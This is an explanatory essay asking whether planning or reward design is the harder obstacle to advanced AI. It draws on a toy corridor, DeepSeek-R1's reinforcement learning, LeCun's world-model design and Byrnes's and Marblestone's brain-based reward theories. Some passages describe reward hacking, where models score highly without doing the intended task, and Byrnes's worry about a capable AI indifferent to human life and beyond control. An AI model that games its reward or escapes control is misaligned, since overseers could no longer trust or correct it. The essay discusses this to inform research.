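# Is planning or reward design the harder part of building advanced AI, and what would the answer mean for timelines?

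## What reward and planning are, and what "harder" can mean

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI system acts, a rule called the reward function gives a numerical score to its actions or their results, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward design means choosing and writing the reward function, including the tasks and graders used to apply it. Planning means choosing actions by working out what different sequences of actions would lead to.

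Researchers disagree about whether planning or reward design is the main obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some think rewards are easy to supply and planning is the hard part. Others think most of the difficulty is in the reward, or that human experts will have to write rewards one field at a time. Much of this disagreement depends on what people mean by "hard", and a problem small enough to solve by hand helps to distinguish the meanings.

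### A corridor of five squares

As an example, five squares in a row are numbered 0 to 4. A learner starts on square 0 and moves left or right, one square at a time. If it tries to move left from square 0, it stays there. Reaching square 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move earns 0.

The square the learner occupies is the state, and the two moves are the actions. The reward function is one line of code that returns 1 if the new square is 4 and 0 otherwise. A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will follow from an action. Here it is a short list of facts such as "right from 2 leads to 3". The set-up also needs a discount, which here multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each extra move of delay. Without it, a learner that took a thousand moves to reach the goal would score as well as one that went straight there.

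A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a given state. We can find the best achievable values in the corridor by working backwards. On square 3, one move right earns the reward, so the value is 1. Square 2 is one move further away, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The same step gives 0.81 for square 1 and 0.729 for square 0. In general, the value of a square is the reward for the best move plus 0.9 times the value of the square where that move ends.

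Suppose a planner starts on square 0 with a world model and no value function, and simulates sequences of moves. There are two sequences of one move, four of two moves and eight of three. All eight earn nothing, so a planner that looks three moves ahead has no basis for choosing right over left. It must look four moves ahead, through 16 sequences, of which exactly one (right, four times) reaches the goal. With the goal 20 moves away there are 1,048,576 sequences, and with the goal 30 moves away there are more than a billion, but moving the goal changes only one number in the one-line reward function.

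The billion overstates the difficulty, because all those sequences pass through the same 31 squares, and a less naive planner would work backwards through those squares once. But that shortcut works only when there are few states. A warehouse with 30 doors, each open or shut, has over a billion states even though its description fits on a page. In their textbook *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, Geffner and Bonet say that the main challenges in planning are computational, and that every model they consider is intractable in the worst case when its description is compact.

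Planning is also only one way to act well. Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, distinguishes actions that a designer hardwires, actions that a system learns and actions that it computes from a model. The hardwired rule "always go right" solves the corridor because the designer has done the planning beforehand. A learner with no world model can start by moving at random. It takes 20 moves on average to reach square 4 for the first time, but over many runs it can learn good estimates of the squares' values. After that, it only needs to look one move ahead and choose right, which leads to a square worth 0.81, over left, which leads to one worth 0.729. This kind of learning replaces planning at the moment of action, but it requires a lot of experience beforehand.

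### How a language model learns from reward

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describe how the same idea works for language models. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code, clicking buttons or reasoning in text, and makes several attempts. A grader scores each attempt. It may be a software test, or another model that applies a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Training then uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make successful behaviour more likely. The simulated setting is called an RL environment. It might be a code repository with a bug and a failing test, or a copy of a spreadsheet program where the model must build a table that matches a reference solution.

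DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an unusually full account of one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run is old for this field, but its basic method is still widely used. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check of the result, as the dominant way to train language models to reason after their initial training.

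Each step of DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero used 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. The grader compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran code against a set of tests. A second reward of equal weight covered the layout of the response, and neither reward graded the reasoning that led to the answer.

The update compares attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and we ignore the layout reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.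 After 10,400 such steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single try.

If all 16 attempts fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this among the method's fundamental limitations. A corridor learner that never happens to reach square 4 has the same problem. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The model also learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts succeed.

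DeepSeek's method also assigns credit crudely, giving every word of a successful attempt the same weight, including the false starts. An older algorithm trains a second network, called a value function, to estimate the likely final reward from a half-written answer. DeepSeek's method omits this network, which saves a great deal of computation and avoids a prediction that *DeepSeek-R1* describes as inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end.

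### Where the planning happens

A language model of this kind has no separate planner either. A chess program typically has a search routine that someone wrote, and *DeepSeek-R1* contrasts its model with one such routine, Monte Carlo tree search, which samples paths through a branching tree of possible continuations. A reasoning model instead writes at length before it answers, trying an approach, checking it, dropping it and starting on another. DeepSeek's engineers did not teach R1-Zero to do this. Its answers grew longer during training, eventually by hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning. A model that can use tools can also run code and read the result, which a pure planner would have to predict.

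Language models can do some planning internally, without writing it out. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the models that planned, they found internal features that represented a later word, such as "accountant", and caused the model to write "an" instead of "a". This ability increased with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

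Findings like these depend on what counts as evidence. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that researchers can detect inside a model from information that affects what the model writes. Only experiments that interfere with the model's internal activity can establish such an effect. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) cites work in which models learned to solve many-step problems in a single pass through the network once their training included easier cases, so the architecture may not be the barrier. For now, long plans probably appear mostly in models' written reasoning, but this is a guess based on small models, and the largest ones may differ.

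This complicates the question of which part is harder. In the corridor, the reward and the planner are separate pieces of code that one can compare. In R1-Zero, training against the reward brought out the planning. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. It also notes that the underlying model had already been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Better planning in such a system might come from a better reward, more pretraining or a longer RL run, and one can't tell which from the finished model.

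### Four meanings of "hard"

"Harder" can mean **longer to write down**. The corridor's reward is short, and so is the usual reward for mathematics, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives as 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. But that rule relies on a large stock of questions with known answers. DeepSeek had no such short rule for helpfulness, so it used a neural network with the same architecture as the model itself, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. Planning code can be short too. A dozen lines will list and score every sequence of moves in the corridor. Anyone who compares reward and planning by length has to decide whether to count only the rule or also everything it relies on.

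"Harder" can also mean **requiring more computation**. Planning has the worse reputation here, for the reason Geffner and Bonet give, but rewards can also be slow to compute. DeepSeek held back from large-scale RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate.

Other things are **hard to discover by research**. They may take decades to find, even if they are short and inexpensive to use once found. A programmer in 1980 could have written R1-Zero's reward for mathematics, but nobody then had a learner that such a simple rule could improve. A missing idea about planning or rewards might be just as short. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, leaves open how to build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing.

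Finally, a thing can be **hard to get right**. Suppose the corridor's designer worries that the learner will take too long to find square 4, and adds a small bonus for every move to the right, a technique known as reward shaping. With a bonus of 0.1, the best policy is still to reach square 4. With a bonus of 0.3, a learner on square 3 can step right, collect 1.3 and end the run, or it can move back and forth between squares 3 and 2 forever, which is worth 1.42 after discounting, so the best policy is never to reach square 4. Both versions fit on one line and take almost no computation, and nothing in the code shows which one is bad.

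People who build RL environments constantly run into reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as their top quality criterion, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to check for it. Planners have a similar problem, because even a faultless search can return a useless route if the world model contains one false entry.

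So someone who calls rewards easy because they are short may not disagree with someone who calls them hard because they can go wrong in unexpected ways.

### Capable systems and intended behaviour

Suppose the designer meant the learner to stop on square 3 but typed 4 in the reward by mistake. Training goes perfectly, and the learner takes the shortest route to square 4 every time. The reward was good enough to produce a capable system, but not one that does what the designer wants.

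R1-Zero is a milder case of the same thing. Its reward produced a large gain in mathematics, but nothing in the reward discouraged reasoning that was hard to read. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The reasoning became more readable, but performance fell slightly.

The two standards require different evidence. A competition score shows that a reward suffices for capability on that kind of problem, but it tells us little about whether the system will behave as intended elsewhere. Someone can consistently think that a simple reward would be enough to build a very powerful AI system and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would make it safe.

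The answer could matter for timelines, the forecasts of when AGI or some other stated level of AI will arrive. If the obstacle is the amount of computation planning needs, spending on hardware will gradually overcome it at a rate forecasters can at least try to extrapolate, whereas they have no such trend for a missing research idea. If experts have to write the rewards for each field, advanced AI would reach some professions years before others, depending on how quickly companies can recruit those experts and check their work. If the difficulty is only in getting AI to behave as intended, it might not delay capable systems at all, unless developers or governments decided to wait for a solution.

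## The view that rewards are simple and planning is hard

Board games are the clearest case of a simple reward and a difficult search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its programmers didn't build openings, sacrifices or the value of a queen into the reward. AlphaZero learned about those by playing against itself and searching ahead through possible continuations. The reward sets the program's goal, but its skill at reaching that goal comes from the rest of the program. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain in order to make brain-like AI safe, points out that if the programmers swapped the signs for winning and losing, the same program would become very good at losing.

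*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes a general claim of this kind. It proposes that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities we associate with intelligence could all arise from an agent's efforts to maximise a reward in a rich environment. The reward could be quite trivial, such as the paper's example of +1 for each round pebble collected. An agent that was extremely good at earning it might have to understand tides, drive vehicles and persuade people to help.

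An agent may still be unable to learn from a reward that is sufficient in this sense. If it starts out moving at random in a car park, it may never touch a round pebble, and it would then learn nothing, like R1-Zero on questions it always got wrong. DeepMind faced a version of this problem with StarCraft II, a video game with many units and hidden information. Winning is as easy to score as in chess, but DeepMind trained its program to imitate people, using 971,000 of their games, before starting reinforcement learning.

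In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that the difficulty arises partly because a reward is a single number, which gives a learner very little information. A game of Go may last 200 moves and produce one piece of information at the end, whereas a system that predicts what a camera will see next can check itself against a large amount of data every second. He therefore wants AI systems to get most of their knowledge from prediction, which leaves reward with "a relatively minor role".

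LeCun's claim is compatible with that of Silver and his colleagues, though he presents it as a reply to them. *Reward is enough* is mainly about what an agent needs to aim at, while LeCun's objection is about where its knowledge comes from. An agent could learn nearly everything by prediction and still have a one-line reward, which is roughly how R1-Zero worked. If LeCun is right, the reward can stay simple and most of the difficulty is in the rest of the system.

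### Which rewards a general intelligence needs

AlphaZero only had to play board games. To work out what a general intelligence would need, Byrnes starts from the human brain, which he divides in two. The learning subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex and produces useless output early in life, then improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely inborn and supplies the rewards. A human cortex and a squirrel's may run similar learning algorithms, but the human one gets rewarded for things like social status and the squirrel's for burying nuts. (Byrnes says that this is oversimplified.)

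Byrnes then sorts possible inborn drives into three categories. Category A contains whatever a brain needs to become generally intelligent. His main candidate is curiosity, because a learner that knows nothing can't know that exploration is useful. The drive may become unnecessary later. An engineer trying to invent a better solar cell will look for surprising results even if she doesn't enjoy surprises, because she has learned that this works. Without some direction, a curious learner might only study things like the shapes of clouds, so he adds a drive to attend to people, language and perhaps technology. He also includes some signals that help set up the learning subsystem.

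Category B is everything else humans are born with, including hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and the wish for status. Category C covers drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Programmers can add any category C drives they like, so the capability argument depends on whether an AI system could do without category B.

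Byrnes thinks it could, and his main evidence is people with unusual social instincts. He describes highly capable sociopaths who understand science, technology and other people, and who carry out elaborate plans. They can answer questions about ethics correctly, though the answers don't motivate them. If an AI system could do everything such a person can do, he says, we would call it AGI without hesitation. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient whom researchers call SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. All of these people have general intelligence, despite having very different social drives.

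This is decent evidence that intelligence can develop with very different settings of the social drives, but weaker evidence that it can develop with none. Byrnes suspects that these people have the same inborn circuits as everyone else, at different strengths, and he notes that sociopaths are still more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. They also grew up among other people and learned language from them. Byrnes puts a drive to attend to faces and voices in category A, and that drive already looks a lot like a social instinct. The essential category may therefore be larger than his short list, and he allows that it may contain things he hasn't thought of.

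If the list is about right, coding it might not take long. Machine learning researchers have studied artificial curiosity for years, and it helped them with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which ordinary rewards are very rare. A drive to attend to speech needs little more than a program that can tell speech from other sounds, even imperfectly. Byrnes suggests that a competent researcher might get the whole set working after "just a couple tries", but he adds that it may be extremely hard and that nobody can currently predict this well. Nobody has yet tested the easy case by building the system.

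Byrnes thinks today's AI is missing the brain's whole algorithm for learning and planning. People can found a company and run it for years. He thinks language models can't, and that the difference has nothing to do with reward functions. He also notes that a person learns to drive in about 30 hours, with a brain that evolved long before cars, while companies have spent 15 years and billions of dollars on driving software. The comparison is a little unfair, since engineers spent a century fitting cars and roads to human eyes and hands, and a learner driver has already had many years of practice at seeing and moving. A better search routine alone wouldn't supply what he thinks is missing, because the brain also has to build the world model it searches and learn which predicted outcomes are valuable.

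Byrnes's optimism about rewards applies only to capability. He expects that a quite simple reward function could produce a system far more capable than any human, and that the system would be indifferent to whether people live or die. The drives behind human kindness are in category B. Nobody yet knows how they work in enough detail to copy them, and nobody has a replacement from category C that would reliably keep such a system under control. He has therefore called for a research field devoted to reward function design. He says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and devotes the rest to how to maximise it, which he attributes to neglect rather than to the choice of reward being easy.

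### LeCun's hard-wired costs

LeCun's 2022 proposal divides an AI system along similar lines and gives more engineering detail. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. A memory stores states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the current task.

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the system tries to make it small. The cost of a state s is

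C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of basic drives that the designer writes by hand. For a robot, these might include avoiding overheating, keeping the battery charged, standing upright and exploring new situations. LeCun insists that training must never change these drives, or the system could drift towards bad behaviour. The configurator can, however, change their weights to suit the task. TC is the critic, a learned estimate of future intrinsic costs, equivalent to a value function with the sign reversed.

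For example, such a system might have to move a trolley from position 0 to position 4 and stop there. The cost is the squared distance from 4, and the world model is "new position = old position + push". The actor first proposes a push of 1. The world model predicts position 1, where the cost is (1 − 4)² = 9. The slope of the cost there is 2 × (1 − 4) = −6, so a slightly harder push would lower the cost. The actor adjusts the push and repeats the calculation until the predicted position is 4. The trolley doesn't move until then. In a longer task, the actor adjusts a sequence of actions to reduce the total predicted cost, carries out the first one or two, observes the result and plans again.

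In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner isn't given the formula for the reward. It would have to push the trolley to learn that a push of 1 gives a penalty of 9, and push it again to learn whether 1.1 is better. LeCun's design avoids those trials if the world model is accurate. It can also avoid some of the planning, because once the system has planned a certain kind of action many times, it can train a faster module to produce that action directly, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

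LeCun says that designing and training world models is the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. He calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal, because it has to find the right subgoals for a complex task and he doesn't specify how. He claims that stating an objective is considerably simpler than programming all the behaviour that would achieve it, but he doesn't claim that the intrinsic cost would be easy to write.

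Some of LeCun's proposed drives look very hard to write. A gauge can measure a robot's battery level, but he also suggests that a robot could find human pain unpleasant, and no gauge measures that. The hand-written cost module would have to recognise pain in whatever internal description of the world the robot had learned. Byrnes has argued that the design could lead to kind and controllable AI only if someone solves a hard, open problem about this module. So LeCun and Byrnes seem to agree that most of the capability comes from the other modules, but they disagree about how much work this one still needs for the system to be safe.

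### How hard planning is in theory

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published four years later, discusses an older version of the same division. Classical AI needed one component to search for solutions and another to check whether a proposed solution was good. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver on this principle in the 1950s. According to LeCun, they didn't realise that the search would usually be intractable.

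His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Checking the length of a route only takes addition. But with 10 cities to visit there are 3,628,800 possible orders, and with 20 there are about 2.4 billion billion. More generally, a planner with b choices at each of n steps has bⁿ possible plans. The corridor had b = 2, and b is far larger in most real situations.

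Counting plans doesn't prove that planning is hard, as the shortcut in the corridor showed. Stronger evidence came in 1994, when the computer scientist Tom Bylander studied classical planning, in which the planner knows the starting situation and exactly what each action does. He proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is "PSPACE-complete". PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (technically, polynomial in the length of the problem's description), no matter how long it takes. "Complete" means that anyone who found a fast method for all classical planning could convert it into a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE, including the travelling salesman problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Bylander's result holds even if each action has no more than two preconditions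 and two effects.

Planning is hard partly because a plan can be far longer than the description of the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A few lines can describe the puzzle with 30 discs, but the shortest solution takes 1,073,741,823 moves.

But Bylander's theorem is about the worst case. It implies that we shouldn't expect a method that is fast on every planning problem, but it doesn't show how hard the usual ones are. If each of the warehouse's 30 doors opens with a push, a robot can just open the ones in its way. A delivery driver who always goes to the nearest remaining address will usually get a tolerable route, even if it isn't the shortest.

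The theorem also applies to brains, yet people plan weddings and build bridges. Either these tasks are much easier than the worst case or people settle for plans that are good enough, and probably both. So worst-case complexity can't explain why a machine would plan less well than a person. Asking how people keep their searches small is more useful than asking how hard planning is in the worst case.

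### Planning in levels

A large part of the answer seems to be that people plan in levels, which AI researchers call hierarchical planning. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports LeCun's example of a woman in a New York office who wants to go to Paris. At the top level, her plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. To get to the airport, she needs to go down to the street and find a taxi, and to reach the street, she needs to stand up and walk to the lift. She never plans the trip as a sequence of muscle movements, and she doesn't decide how to step around a chair until she sees it.

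In the corridor, with the goal 20 moves away, the naive planner had 1,048,576 sequences to consider. If someone marks squares 5, 10 and 15 as subgoals, the planner can do four separate searches of five moves each, with 32 sequences per search and 128 in total. In general, splitting the route into k equal stages reduces the number of sequences from bⁿ to k × bⁿᐟᵏ.

Levels also help with prediction errors. If a world model is right 99% of the time at each step and can't recover from a mistake, it has a 37% chance of predicting 100 steps correctly. If it could cover the same 100 steps in 10 larger jumps, each as reliable as one small step, the chance would be 90%. Larger jumps can be this reliable if they leave out detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. We can predict that he will mix flour, milk and eggs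 and then pour the batter into a pan, but we can predict the exact path of his hands only a moment ahead.

Finding the subgoals is the hard part. In the corridor, any square on the way to the goal will do as a subgoal, but getting to the airport doesn't help a traveller who has left her passport at home. The top-level plan has to include the passport but not the chair. LeCun wrote in 2022 that most existing methods required people to define the intermediate actions in advance. He wanted systems to learn them, and he called hierarchical planning "a largely unsolved problem".

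LeCun has kept to most of this since. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their own actions, and that planning requires a world model that can predict them. LeCun, who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, told an audience in Paris in September that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In the conversation with Manyika, he again calls for hierarchical models, in which the higher levels drop detail and predict further ahead, but he doesn't return to the hard-wired cost. He says a computer can check programs and mathematical proofs by itself, but more often a person has to judge whether an answer is good, so building the checker isn't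 always the easier part.

He qualifies his criticism of language models. He accepts that a system which generates many answers and picks the best is searching, though in a primitive way, and he told Gamble that written reasoning is a "very, very inefficient" way to approach real reasoning. An inefficient method can still work if computing power is cheap enough. Running code to see what happens can also replace prediction, but only when mistakes do little harm and can be undone, so an agent can't test an email by sending it.

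### Recent experiments with robots and mazes

LeCun and his colleagues have since tested hierarchical planning in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). A robot arm receives a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. The objective is just to minimize the difference between the predicted outcome and the photograph, measured in the world model's internal representation. A "flat" planner searches directly for arm movements that reduce this difference. The hierarchical version adds a second world model that predicts further ahead in larger steps. It uses this model to choose an intermediate state, and the flat planner then searches for movements that lead there.

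| Task | Flat planner | Hierarchical planner |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push a T-shaped block to a goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Cross a large unfamiliar maze | 44% | 83% |

In the robot tests, both versions used the same kind of low-level world model, trained on the same data, and nobody wrote a special reward for picking up a cup. The final goal stayed the same while the planning changed, so this is some of the most direct evidence that planning is the bottleneck. The samples were small, with 50 attempts for each object and 35 for the drawers, but the difference between 0% and 70% is far too large to be luck. In the simulated tasks, the hierarchical planner also needed up to three times less computation for planning.

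Adding a level doesn't always help. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes putting a similar layer on top of an existing planner without retraining the planner, which did not improve its control over long tasks. *FF-JEPA* (2026) had more success with the T-shaped block, using a high-level planner that learned from unlabelled demonstrations, though its results are preliminary. *H-JEPA* (2026), published in October, trains the levels together and gives each its own representation of the world. Its planner outperformed single-level planning with a fraction of the computation, so how the levels are trained seems to matter a great deal. The tasks are also still short ones with a few objects, or simple mazes, and these systems are far from being able to plan a trip to Paris.

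The flat planner's failure in the cup experiment could be blamed equally on its planning or on the cost it was given. To fetch the cup, the arm first has to move away from its position in the photograph, which raises the cost before lowering it. The flat planner keeps choosing movements that bring the arm closer to that position, so it never picks up the cup. A planner that looked far enough ahead would accept the temporary increase, but the cost also penalises a necessary first move. Researchers had originally tested the flat planner with explicit subgoals, which avoided the problem.

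A hierarchical planner finds its own subgoals, and each subgoal becomes the cost function that the level below tries to minimize. In LeCun's 2022 design, for example, the upper level's decisions feed into the cost modules of the level below. So a system that learned to plan in levels would also have learned to produce its own intermediate rewards.

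## The view that a good reward does much of the work

A hierarchical planner produces its own intermediate rewards, but a designer can also supply them in advance, leaving the system less to work out. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks that animals inherit a rich set of such rewards. He thinks this may be a large part of why people learn so much from so little experience. He made the case in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, and in an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

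He starts with the parts of any learning system: an architecture, which is the layout of its network; a learning rule, which adjusts the network; and a training signal, which determines what the system gets better at. The training signal can be a reward or a loss function, which is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. AI researchers tend to prefer mathematically simple loss functions. For example, a language model spends most of its early training predicting the next token, and the same loss function applies to every token.

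Marblestone suspects that the brain has many specific loss functions, which apply to different regions and switch on at different stages of development, so that together they act as a curriculum. For instance, a baby has to learn to detect eye contact before it can use other people's gaze to learn what they are talking about. Survival would be a poor training signal, because an animal that died could not learn from it. Food, warmth, play and exploration are rewarding much earlier.

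His claim therefore covers more than rewards. LeCun's complaint that a reward is only a single number is a weaker objection to it, because a brain with hundreds of training signals would receive much more information than a brain with one.

Patel thinks this could also explain how such a small genome can build such a capable learner. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, and only some of it concerns the brain. That is far too little to specify the strength of every connection between neurons. But Patel says a reward function in the programming language Python is "literally a line". A thousand such lines, at 50 characters each, would take up 50 kilobytes, less than 0.01% of the genome.

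A larger cortex wouldn't need many extra genes either. Marblestone compares enlarging it to changing a network from three layers to eight, which takes hardly any new code. He leans towards the view that the cortex already had most of its potential in earlier mammals, and that new social instincts made a larger one more useful to our ancestors. A child who can learn from an elder how to make a spear, for example, benefits more from extra learning capacity.

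The size of the genome implies that the inborn part of the brain has a compact description, but not that most of that description concerns rewards. A few simple drives and an excellent general learning algorithm would also fit into 750 megabytes. The thousand lines also leave out whatever they rely on, since a rule about spiders needs something that can detect spiders. Even if that code is short, evolution may have needed hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find it, so it could still be very hard for researchers to discover.

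### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Inborn rewards have to apply to things that none of our ancestors encountered. A scientist may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but her genes contain no description of a scientist. They also can't specify which neurons represent that idea, because her brain had to learn it. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever had told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires. Marblestone thinks Byrnes has one and explains it using the example of a spider.

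Suppose a small, dark object moves quickly towards someone's body. The superior colliculus, a largely inborn visual system in the midbrain, detects it and triggers a flinch. The flinch also produces a negative reward. So far, only things that look roughly like a scuttling insect cause this reaction.

Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, then learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Their inputs come from the learned world model, which by now includes the concept of a spider. Every flinch provides a training example. The neurons keep their connections to inputs that help predict the flinch and lose the rest.

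The word "spider" activates the same concept. So when a friend says there's a spider on your back, the predictor responds, even though you have never flinched at that sentence before. The steering subsystem receives this prediction and can react much as it would to a visible spider.

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, for reactions such as laughing, crying and tasting salt. The genes would only have to specify a predictor and a crude detector for each reaction, and the learning subsystem would learn the rest.

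In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone describes an earlier computational model that works similarly. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed in 2012 that infants have an inborn detector for one thing making another move. A hand usually causes the movement, so the detector can provide labels for learning to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can recognise hands and faces can then learn to tell where someone is looking.

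There is also some evidence that brains use many separate training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory are still far from validated.

If the theory is right, a crude inborn reward can lead to sophisticated motives, but only in a brain that learns good concepts. A learner that couldn't form a general idea of a spider would never do more than flinch at small, dark objects. How well the rewards work would therefore depend heavily on the learning algorithm.

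### Counting cell types in the mouse brain

Marblestone's main anatomical evidence is that the steering subsystem seems to contain many more cell types than the cortex. In a circuit that has to work without learning, each neuron must connect to the right other neurons as the brain develops. He thinks neurons do this mostly through distinctive proteins, which requires distinct cell types. A general learning network could repeat a few types many times.

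The atlas he cites is *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, by Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023). They sampled 92 locations in the brains of 55 mice and measured gene activity in 4,388,420 cell nuclei. A program grouped similar nuclei and kept splitting the groups as long as at least three marker genes distinguished them. This produced 4,998 clusters, 97% of which were neurons. The team located 1,937 of the clusters on slices of another mouse's brain. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, both parts of the brainstem.

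In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern. They began with about 7 million mouse cells, kept about 4 million after quality checks and sorted them into 5,322 clusters. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The cortex and closely related regions such as the hippocampus together had an intermediate number, although they have 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures.

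The human brain may be similar. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* discusses an unusually varied group of neurons that is most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain, and least common in the region that includes the cortex.

This is reasonable evidence for a lot of inborn wiring outside the cortex, but much of that wiring may have nothing to do with rewards. The brainstem also controls breathing, eye movements and reflexes, and the hypothalamus regulates hormones and body temperature. Yao and colleagues suggest that these regions have many dedicated cell types because they handle feeding, reproduction and other survival functions. These functions probably need drives, but they also need circuits that keep the body running.

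The counts also depend on the method. Langlieb and colleagues found 13 clusters of neurons that use dopamine and 102 that use acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. Yao and colleagues found 67 dopamine clusters and 48 acetylcholine clusters. Yao's team warns that some of its clusters may not be true cell types, and found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ less from one another than those in the cortex do. Langlieb's team doesn't yet know which clusters are fixed during development and which can change with experience.

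Studies of individual circuits give more direct evidence, because they can show that a particular circuit produces a particular drive. In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. But mice have these circuits and thousands of cell types without having human intelligence, so a complicated set of rewards isn't enough to produce it. Marblestone's case therefore depends on which rewards people have and what kind of learner receives them.

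### How much of human ability the rewards explain

Byrnes developed his theory of Thought Assessors mainly to explain human motives, and he hopes the explanation will help researchers make AI safe. He thinks language models lack the brain's learning and planning algorithm rather than its rewards.

People learn to drive quickly, but that doesn't settle the matter either. A commenter on Byrnes's work credits this speed mostly to earlier experience and a road system built for people, and notes that an immigrant who speaks neither English nor Welsh couldn't pass the British driving theory test even with a better reward function. Marblestone could reply that inborn drives helped produce the earlier experience. A teenager can judge distances partly because she spent her childhood running around and throwing things, which she found fun. If so, rewards still helped her learn to drive quickly, but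 it is hard to say how much.

Other differences between brains and language models could explain why people need less data. Marblestone suggests that the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as sounds from images or the reverse, while a language model mostly learns to predict what comes next. He also finds it odd that language models do so well without value functions, because there is good evidence that the brain learns something like them. When Patel asked whether the way AI systems represent information might explain the difference, Marblestone said it was possible and these questions are hard to separate. He calls his view about loss functions a hunch.

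Marblestone's position on capability is close to Byrnes's. Patel asked what drives an AI would need to learn physics and build spaceships if its final goal were only to make paperclips. Marblestone listed curiosity and an interest in other people and social interaction, and called this "pretty minimal". He added that a system already trained on large amounts of text might need even less, since language models have learned language without making eye contact with anyone.

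So his argument is strongest as an explanation of how a child learns from limited experience. An AI company that can train on much of the internet may not need the same help. That help would matter more in fields where data is scarce or expensive, such as running a company, because one attempt can take years.

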